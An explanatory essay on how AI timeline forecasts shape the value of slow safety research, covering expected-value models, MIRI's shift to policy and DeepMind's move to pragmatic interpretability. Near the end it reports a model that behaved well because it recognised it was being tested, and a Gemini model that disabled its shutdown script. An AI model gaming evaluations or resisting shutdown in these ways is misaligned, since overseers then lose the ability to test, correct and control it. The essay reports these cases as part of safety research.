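# How beliefs about AI timelines affect which safety research survives

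## What are AI timelines, and which safety research is slow?

AI timelines are beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or have a stated effect on the world. They matter in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because researchers often choose projects with a date in mind. A researcher who expects machines to outdo human experts within two years has reason to prefer work that will be ready in one, while a researcher who expects this in twenty years can begin a longer project. Forecasts have moved much earlier since 2020, which raises the worry that the field has dropped some of its longer projects too soon.

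### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Every AI timeline is a forecast of when some event will happen, and forecasters choose different events. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, but people draw the line in different places. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares this to hikers climbing through a cloud on a mountain. They can tell when they are below it and when they are above it, but not which step took them into it. Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this event because most plans would need to produce results before it happens.

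The choice of event can shift the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers two versions of the question. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Machines that outperform humans at every task should be able to do every job, so beliefs about technology alone can't explain the 69-year gap. Much of it must come from the wording, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

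Other forecasters pick an event to suit what worries them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center gave a one in three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Two people who agree completely about the technology could still give dates years apart because they have different events in mind.

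### Two forecasts from March 2026

A forecast also spreads its probability over many years, so a single date leaves out most of it. One of Ord's two examples is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* and probably the best-known advocate of short timelines. He forecasts when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would happen by then. His median, the year by which he thought it as likely as not to happen, was 2030. His 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. Someone who heard "four years" and planned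 only for the next term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability in Kokotajlo's forecast.

Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a similar shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. His median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's, and his range includes most of Kokotajlo's and extends decades beyond it. Some of the eight-year difference may arise because the two forecasts are for different events. Ord concludes that most people should hold "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones, which affects planning.

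### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post that Kokotajlo co-wrote, updated his March figures on 10 November. It put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65%. It also forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to the best human research team in the world, would arrive at some point in 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The main reason for the change was a report in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, largely because AI was helping with the research.

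That is a big change based mostly on one piece of evidence, and Lifland and colleagues wrote it up quickly, warning of possible modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. It seems fair to read the surprise either as a reason to believe in shorter timelines or as a reason to trust the model less.

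Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also shortened his timeline. Hunt (2026) reported in October, in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, that Hassabis now expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five. According to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*, Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

Many informed people expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an explosive speed-up in AI research would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports even later forecasts from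 a panel of experts surveyed in April and May. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. Since a median year implies a 50% chance by that date, multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

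Expectations also seem to vary with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in late summer 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work among people who share their expectations.

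Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have generally moved earlier since 2020. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Not every forecaster's estimate has moved steadily earlier, though. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace nearly all remote workers was 2027, and it then moved later before moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) recorded part of this last shift, with his median for the Automated Coder moving from late 2029 to mid-2028.

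People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. But the forecasts Todd could score were mostly about test results and revenue. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. The record is therefore decent evidence about how fast AI gains skills, but much weaker evidence about how soon those skills will transform the world.

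### Fast and slow research agendas

A research agenda is a line of research with a shared goal, shared methods and an account of how success would help. An agenda counts as fast here if people can use its results on current or next-generation models within a year or two, and as slow if usable results will probably take five or more years of human work.

Most of the fast work is testing and safeguards for current models. Researchers try to make a model misbehave before its users can. They test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, train it to refuse such requests, and use other software to monitor it. Because this work starts from an existing model, a finding can change how a company releases that model or the next one.

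Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks every step of the proof. Engineers already use the method on ordinary software. Its most ambitious form in AI safety is guaranteed safe AI, the proposal to release powerful AI only with a checkable proof that its effects stay within stated limits. Formal verification counts as slow safety research partly because someone first has to write those limits in mathematics.

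Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and rational choice are. One typical problem is how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself, since textbook decision theory assumes the chooser is outside the world. Supporters of agent foundations hope the answers will give a basis for alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Researchers are still working on the concepts, and practical methods would have to come later.

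Ambitious interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks nearly completely. A neural network consists of a huge set of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, and no engineer decides what each number is for. Explaining a large network nearly completely is a far bigger job than looking for one thing at a time, such as an internal sign that a model is lying. Researchers with that more modest aim may have something useful within months.

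### Serial time

Slow agendas would be less of a problem if money could speed them up. Often it can't, because part of the work takes serial time: calendar time that a piece of research needs because its steps must follow one another, however many people join. Suppose that a project contains S years of steps that have to happen in order, plus P person-years of work that a team can share out. With n researchers it takes

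S + P/n years.

If S is 3 and P is 12, four researchers finish in six years, twelve finish in four, and 1,200 finish in three years and about four days. Real teams take longer, since large groups spend time keeping one another informed.

Ord's example of a book shows the same thing on a small scale. An author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out and then wait for readers to act on it, which Ord estimates takes about five years. A second author wouldn't halve that time. Some research steps also depend on earlier ones. Someone has to write a specification before anyone can prove that a system meets it, and a theorist who settles on the wrong definition of a goal may find out only after trying to build on it. New fields also need trained people, and a doctorate takes years whatever the budget.

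An agenda can also be slow only because few people work on it, in which case hiring helps. Slow agendas of both kinds look alike from outside because they make little progress per year, but funders should treat them very differently.

### What "slow" does not mean

Slow safety research can be theoretical or experimental. Agent foundations is theoretical, while ambitious interpretability is largely experimental. Plenty of theory is also quick to use, including elementary statistics that a company can apply in an afternoon. For example, if a tester runs a model 3,000 times on independent, representative inputs and sees no failure, the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence.

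Slow research can also address present risks. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) object to sorting work on AI and society into "near-term" and "long-term", because people use these terms for at least four distinctions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. How long the research takes is not one of the four, and it varies separately from them. Testing whether next year's model would resist being switched off is fast work on an extreme risk. Proving that the software in a medical device can't deliver a fatal dose may take years, but the danger exists today.

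Calling an agenda slow is also a forecast of how long its research will take, and such forecasts have been poor lately. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. An agenda in which most of the work is proving things may now look much faster than it did in 2024, while one that still lacks the right concepts may not have sped up much. Part of an agenda can also become useful before the whole does.

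### Has slow work been dropped too early?

Researchers leave a subject for many reasons, some of them good. Results may disappoint, a better method may appear, or researchers may expect AI systems to do the work more cheaply soon. A shrinking agenda is therefore by itself weak evidence of premature abandonment, which is the problem worth examining. Abandonment is premature when the expected value of the research, on the evidence available at the time, still justified continuing.

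The words "then available" make the charge hard to prove. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, that won't show that someone who gave up a ten-year project in 2025 chose badly, just as a house that never burns down doesn't show that the insurance was a waste. Judging the choice requires knowing what the person believed about timing, how much the work was likely to yield and at what stage, and whether timing was the reason for stopping. Formal verification is a good main test case because its long history outside AI safety provides a record of what the work costs and how long it takes.

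## Why would expecting powerful AI soon make slow research worth less?

Safety research that is finished after transformative AI arrives will probably come too late to shape it. The sooner someone expects transformative AI, the less a long project is worth to them, even if they are sure the project would succeed. For a project that takes d years, the expected value is

V(d) = Σ p(t) × w(t), summed over every year t later than d.

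Here p(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t, and w(t) is how much the finished research would matter if it did. The sum excludes years up to d because the research isn't finished by then. Much of the dispute over slow research is about w(t), though forecasters also disagree about p(t).

### What lateness costs

Suppose first that a result would matter equally whenever AI arrived. On Kokotajlo's figures from March 2026, a project that is ready in January 2033, when the next American presidential term ends, misses the 28% chance of arrival in the current term and the 35% chance in the next, so it keeps 37% of its value. To match a project that is ready immediately, it would have to be 1/0.37, or 2.7 times, as valuable. The same sum for other finishing dates gives:

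| Project ready in | Value kept | Times as valuable it must be to match an immediate project |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 |
| January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 |
| January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 |

Ord's figures are much kinder to slow work. In the essay for Forethought, Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have its effect keeps 80% of its value. It only has to be 1.25 times as good as something immediate. On Kokotajlo's March figures the same book would keep less than half, since his median was 2030. (The two forecasts are for different events, so the comparison is rough.)

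A 2.7-fold discount is large, but projects can differ in value by more than that. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

Newer forecasts make the discount steeper. Under the November update that Kokotajlo co-wrote, a project ready in January 2028, barely a year away, keeps only 35 to 65% of its value. A project ready in 2033 can't keep more than that and probably keeps much less.

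These calculations all give unfinished work a value of zero, which is too low. A half-finished agenda may already have produced something useful, and Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI systems could take over the remaining work.

The sums also overstate the value of fast work, because they assume that it never goes out of date. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models, and the next nine years could change AI as much. Suppose a safeguard for today's models will be obsolete by January 2033. On Kokotajlo's figures, there is a 63% chance that powerful AI arrives before then, while the safeguard is still useful. The slow project would help in the remaining 37% of cases, so it now has to help only 1.7 times as much to have the same expected value. The comparison therefore depends almost as much on how well today's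 safeguards carry over to later systems as on the forecast itself.

### Should early arrival count for more?

Many people in AI safety think that work aimed at powerful AI arriving soon deserves more weight than the probability of that scenario alone would justify. They usually argue that if it does arrive soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work would matter more.

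Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done, so going from 10 researchers to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of one extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that:

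- early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival;
- work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to it;
- the late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work.

Multiplying gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much, even though early arrival was much less likely.

The result is fragile. Individual answers for the last factor ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 gives 0.46, which favours the late problem. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Someone who adds 1% to the field today then leaves it 1% bigger at every later date. On a logarithmic scale, that 1% is worth the same whatever the field's size, so future growth no longer counts against the late problem. Only the probability ratio and the amount of work already done on each problem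 still matter, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, a modest advantage for the late problem. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

In 2015, "soon" meant within two decades. Cotton-Barratt's suggestions for that case included research on how to give a machine the right values, which is close to what people now call slow research. The argument for hurrying left room for a ten-year theoretical project then, but it now counts against a five-year one because people expect powerful AI sooner.

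People also know more about AI that is coming soon. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that a researcher preparing for next year can study roughly the right kind of system, while one preparing for 2040 may be working on the wrong technology. Kokotajlo once considered the opposite idea, that waiting brings knowledge and so favours long timelines. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, he noticed that if AI is far off, much of the waiting only gives people the knowledge they would already have if it were near. He thought the two effects roughly cancelled out, but he wasn't sure.

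The size of these extra weights can determine how much slow research is worth. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, from the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving, gives an example that replaces the date when AI arrives with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come after the first transformative systems. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, endorsed rough figures that place 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% after that. On these figures, a project that is ready in January 2033 keeps 60% of its value.

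Multiplier then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because so few people are working on the problem now and the target is clearer. It cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. After rescaling, the four periods get 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The same project now keeps 32%, so it has lost nearly half of the value it had left, even though nobody changed their forecast of AI progress.

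The newsletter's example is a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the extra weights, the student gives up 15 points of importance by studying in 2027 and 2028 and gains 18, which is 40% of the next 45 points. The degree is therefore worth doing unless the multiplier on the early years exceeds 18/15, or 1.2. The multiplier of three is too rough to settle whether the degree is worth doing, because it came from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question and, according to the post, its multipliers may be "totally wrong".

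In this scheme, research aimed at longer timelines does worse than the degree, because a graduate can work on whatever seems urgent in 2029, while researchers have to guess now what AI will look like when their results are ready. This objection is strongest against work tied to a particular technology. A theorem about rational choice would still hold if language models disappeared, though it might not turn out to be useful.

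### "Short work now, long work later"

According to a popular argument, everyone should do short research projects first, regardless of how likely each timeline is. If powerful AI comes soon, the argument goes, only work done now can help, and if it comes late, there will be time for longer projects afterwards.

Simple counting seems to support this. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, and 100 researchers are available throughout. If they all spend the first five years preparing for early arrival and AI doesn't come, they can all spend the next five preparing for late arrival. Each case gets 500 person-years of work. If they split their time evenly from the start, the early case gets only 250.

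Ord gave another reason to wait in a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk. Distant problems are hard to see clearly, and someone who spends ten years on a particular danger may find that it was the wrong one or that others would have solved it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later. Delaney adds that it is easier to move from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse, because if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, there is time to change plans. He makes an exception for projects whose steps must be done one after another.

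Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which for years worked mainly on the theory of alignment, built a toy model around that exception. In it, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, 1,800 people could finish them in ten years, if a tenth of them did the work correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. Each step in a chunk depends on the one before, so nobody can finish a chunk in less than 25 years. Even with four people working on the chunks in parallel, the whole job takes at least 25 years.

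Suppose AGI is 30 years away. A field that does ten years of shareable work first and then starts on the chunks will finish in year 35, five years too late. If four people start on the chunks immediately, 180 others can wait until year 20 to begin the shareable work, and everything will be ready in year 25. The chunks are only a tenth of the labour, but they have to start first. A total of person-years doesn't show this, because a year of work in 2030 counts the same as one in 2026.

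Soares used the model to make a slightly different point, against safety researchers who also advance AI capabilities and justify it by the alignment progress they make along the way. In the model, if AGI is 26 years off, bringing it forward by two years is fatal even if the field gets all 900 person-years of shareable work in exchange.

In the model, waiting can reduce a project's value, and the earlier formula gives the amount. A project postponed by four years loses its value in every case where AI arrives in the four years after the original finishing date. On Kokotajlo's March figures, moving the finish from January 2033 to January 2037 cuts the value kept from 37% to 24%, a loss of about a third. Urgent work done in the meantime might be worth that much, but someone has to compare the two.

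It is unclear how much alignment research is like this, and the 25 years are only an illustration. Soares's examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where one person had to think for years. He also believes that fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation replaces them, which money can't speed up. Critics object that mathematics and theoretical physics are unusually serial, while engineering can speed up greatly when funding rises sharply, as it does in wartime. Defenders reply that nobody can yet state alignment as an engineering problem. Ord, who recognised the general effect in 2014, was less certain of it than of anything else in his essay. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

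That doubt weakens the case for a 25-year project much more than the case for a six-year one. Research often involves a few years of steps that must be done in order, and if the median forecast for powerful AI is 2030, even that is enough for the results to come too late.

### When slower worlds deserve the weight

Kokotajlo's March figures imply only about a 10% chance that AI will take more than 25 years to beat top experts at virtually everything. A 25-year project would therefore need to be ten times as valuable as an immediate one to be equally worthwhile. Soares has a reason to think it could be. If alignment takes all 1,000 person-years, the shareable 900 achieve nothing alone, and nobody can succeed in under 25 years whatever they work on. Scenarios where AI arrives sooner then add nothing to the value of either fast or slow work, so slow work is no longer discounted relative to fast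 work.

Soares doesn't expect AI to take decades, but he thinks that if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because it had more time. Delaney calls this reasoning "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for planning around the few cards that could still save a losing hand.

People who think catastrophe is unlikely often favor preparing for early arrival instead, because they think most of the danger lies in powerful AI coming unusually soon, with little warning and few safeguards. The disagreement is mostly about whether partial work helps. The possibility of AI being built in 2028 deserves a lot of weight if better testing could cut the risk from 20% to 15%, but hardly any if the risk is near 100% with or without testing. Two people with the same timelines could therefore reasonably disagree about the value of slow research because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

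Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out these weights. It defines leverage as the impact people can expect to have if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. The note compares three dates by which AI might be doing all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It also separates two ways of doing good. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes over, whose value is

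reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI doesn't take over.

The other approach is to make a future without an AI takeover better, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. The value of this work is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that there is no takeover.

The first formula contains a term that arguments about timelines usually leave out. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the future would go badly anyway. The note's two co-authors separately estimated the chance of something close to the best possible future, given no takeover:

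| Estimate by | If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First co-author | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Second co-author | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Both co-authors gave 2035 the highest figure. They thought that if powerful AI arrived very early, a handful of people would be more likely to seize control, and that if it arrived late, authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence. The 2035 figure is about 1.3 times the 2027 figure for one co-author and 1.5 times for the other. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on arrival in 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more in that case than with arrival in 2035.

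Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. It recommends that funders concerned with takeover aim at scenarios closer to 2035, and that people trying to improve the future in other ways tentatively aim at about 2045. This is fairly good news for slow agendas, because most research projects need funders as well as researchers, and a six-year project that starts now would be ready before 2035.

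The numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily, though. The co-authors differ about fivefold in their estimates for 2027, describe some of their inputs as "illegible guesses", and say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have ranked the short scenario highest. Their more durable contribution is pointing out the missing term, which should make people suspicious of any claim that early scenarios obviously matter most.

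Compounding is the other main argument for giving weight to later years. Money earns returns, researchers train other researchers, and early findings guide later work. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of AI safety's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. A footnote in the note's forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, bases this on membership growth of 10 to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020 and growth in committed money of about 24% a year up to 2021, excluding funds from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

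If growth continued at those rates from 2027 to 2035, the community would be two to six times as large. But each extra researcher matters less in a bigger field, under Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule. Compounding therefore adds much more value to slow projects that cause growth, such as training people or founding a subject, than to a lone researcher's ten-year proof that would attract nobody else.

### Does the safety community underrate slow work?

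In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that people working on transformative AI are probably underrating work that needs five or more years to pay off, such as foundational research, doctorates and new fields. He reasons that the discount on such work is small under his own timelines, and that the payoff is large when the work compounds. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

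Those examples show that slow projects can achieve an enormous amount, but Ord picked them knowing how they turned out. Most new organisations don't grow ten-thousandfold, and a fair estimate must include the ones that failed. Ord does accept that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

In a comment on the Forethought essay, Greenblatt agreed that people should hold broad distributions over AI timelines but still thought most of them should focus on short ones. His own timelines were shorter than Ord's, with perhaps a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI came late, but thought work aimed at long timelines was less useful if AI came early.

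The second claim is close to true by definition for research that isn't finished in time, but the first is less certain. Studying how to monitor a current model may produce lasting lessons, while a test written for one product may stop being useful once that product is replaced. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that much of the effort should go into improving futures without a takeover, where effort has more leverage if timelines are longer. He didn't accept it, but said he was very uncertain.

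Another commenter wrote that the community was not well prepared even for early AI, because much of the research on problems other than alignment rests on an unstated assumption that there will be years to act on the results. If so, a field can do too little to prepare for early AI and still neglect slow technical research, because much of its work is neither urgent nor foundational.

How much value slow research loses also depends on the researcher's experience. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes newcomers who adopt short timelines and immediately abandon their other plans for agendas that might produce results quickly, often without the skills to contribute much. It recommends writing down the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and choosing the plan with the highest expected impact across all three. A student with almost no chance of contributing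 by 2027 may lose very little by choosing a slow project.

When Wiblin interviewed him in July, Ord's median estimate was still 2038. He agreed that short-timeline work has special advantages because it is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the time when society is least prepared. But he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He wanted different people to specialise in different horizons rather than all plan for the same one.

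It is harder to establish whether they are all making it. Ord based his worry partly on seeing many more appeals for short-timeline work than for long-timeline work, and admitted that he didn't know how the field's effort was divided. Multiplier argued for more weight on the early years, but also expressed uncertainty about whether the field's current division was far wrong.

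## Have safety organisations dropped slow research because time seemed short?

Organisations rarely explain in detail why they stop a line of research, so it is usually hard to tell whether AI timelines played a part. Two exceptions are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which moved from alignment research to policy and public communication in 2023, and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks in 2025. Both mentioned a shortage of time, but both also thought their research had gone badly, which would have been a reason to stop even if powerful AI were decades away.

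### MIRI's move from research to policy

MIRI had changed course several times before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations. In 2017 it began a separate, engineering-heavy research programme, which was its main focus until 2020.

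MIRI gave up on its engineering programme first. In December 2020, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, quoted this in a 2024 strategy post. According to Bourgon, in the two years after Soares's statement, staff looked for better plans, wrote up their views and gave both research programmes smaller-scale support. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, but MIRI did not try to expand it.

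In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and only turned to communications and governance in 2023. People often link this change of direction to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't explain cutbacks that began two years earlier. Earlier advances may have contributed, since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but the reason Soares gave was that the research didn't look promising enough.

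Bourgon said MIRI made the 2023 decision because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had gained some hope in talking to governments and the public. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. These staff already had short timelines, but it now seemed more plausible to them that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas.

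The public's reaction was a pleasant surprise to MIRI, which would not have predicted it at the start of the year. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the Senate's Democratic leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to cause doomsday.

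MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Research remained one of its aims, but it had become "more pessimistic that such work will have time to bear fruit" unless policy could give the field more time. This is the clearest statement by any safety organisation that a lack of time had made its own slow research less promising.

However, MIRI's own timelines were long enough for some slow projects. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers on how soon they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one answer of 52. A six-year project started then would finish three years before the median date, but the 25-year chains of work in Soares's toy model would end after most of those polled expected AGI. MIRI's timelines were a strong reason to give up only if alignment needs decades of work, which is roughly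 what its leaders believed.

Yudkowsky and Soares went further and thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. It should first find ways to make people cleverer, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and the cleverer people could then work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares had concluded that the job was too big for the time available, and tried to get more time. They hadn't lost patience with slow work, since their plan was slower than the research it would replace.

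One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, recorded her disagreement in a footnote. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and wanted to keep a substantial focus on it. Unlike the old programme, the research she wanted would involve more experimental staff and technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and theoretical frameworks that drew on agent foundations. She also wanted faster results, and called the open questions about safety standards a priority for the next one or two years.

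Lack of money doesn't explain the change. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In 2025 it spent about $7.1 million, near the top of the earlier range, but on different work.

### What happened to agent foundations

The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become an independent group that used MIRI's charitable status and raised its own money, but they decided to part ways instead. A staff member said the leaders as a group didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad the research existed.

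The failure that Soares announced in 2020 was that of MIRI's engineering programme, not agent foundations, which had a better reputation inside MIRI. Another employee later described the agent foundations team as a clear success, with ideas that had become basic to discussions of agency across the field. If that is right, MIRI closed a programme that had produced good research because it no longer expected good research of that kind to be enough.

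The obvious objection to the closure is that a halt to AI development is only worth having if people use the extra time. Agent foundations research would use it, and if MIRI did win another twenty years, somebody would need to have continued the research in the meantime. One supporter drafted an open letter against the closure for a related reason. He thought the research should be ready for a period when AI systems could help with it. He never published the letter. After talking to the team's members, he decided that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda than staying in an organisation with little hope for its work.

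That new home was slow to appear. Supporters set up AFFINE, which applied for grants for several former MIRI researchers but got fairly small sums, and the researchers were still most likely to apply for funding individually. Research on agent foundations has continued. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a series of annual surveys, lists ten pieces of work that year under agent foundations and another four under "tiling agents", the problem of how a system could rewrite itself without losing its original goals.

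Short timelines were probably necessary for MIRI's decision but not sufficient. Its researchers would have had much less reason to call the work too slow if they had expected AGI in fifty years, but nine years might have seemed long enough if the work had been going well. It is harder to say whether MIRI abandoned agent foundations too early. The small grants since then show that other funders weren't eager to take over, but they may have been making the same judgement about timing.

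### DeepMind's interpretability pivot

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer them completely. The announcement carried some weight because Neel Nanda, who runs the team, helped to found the field. He presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

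The team now starts with a problem that matters for making AGI go well, then looks for a task on today's models that will show whether a method helps. Its main example came from Anthropic, where the rate of misbehaviour in the usual alignment tests fell unexpectedly to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with the belief that it was being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and they understood very little else about its internal workings.

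DeepMind's researchers also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their experiments, a Gemini model working through maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to make clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

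Google DeepMind gave three reasons for the pivot:

- models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming or recognising tests;
- ambitious interpretability, by the team and by others, had made disappointing progress;
- most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and many actions in a row.

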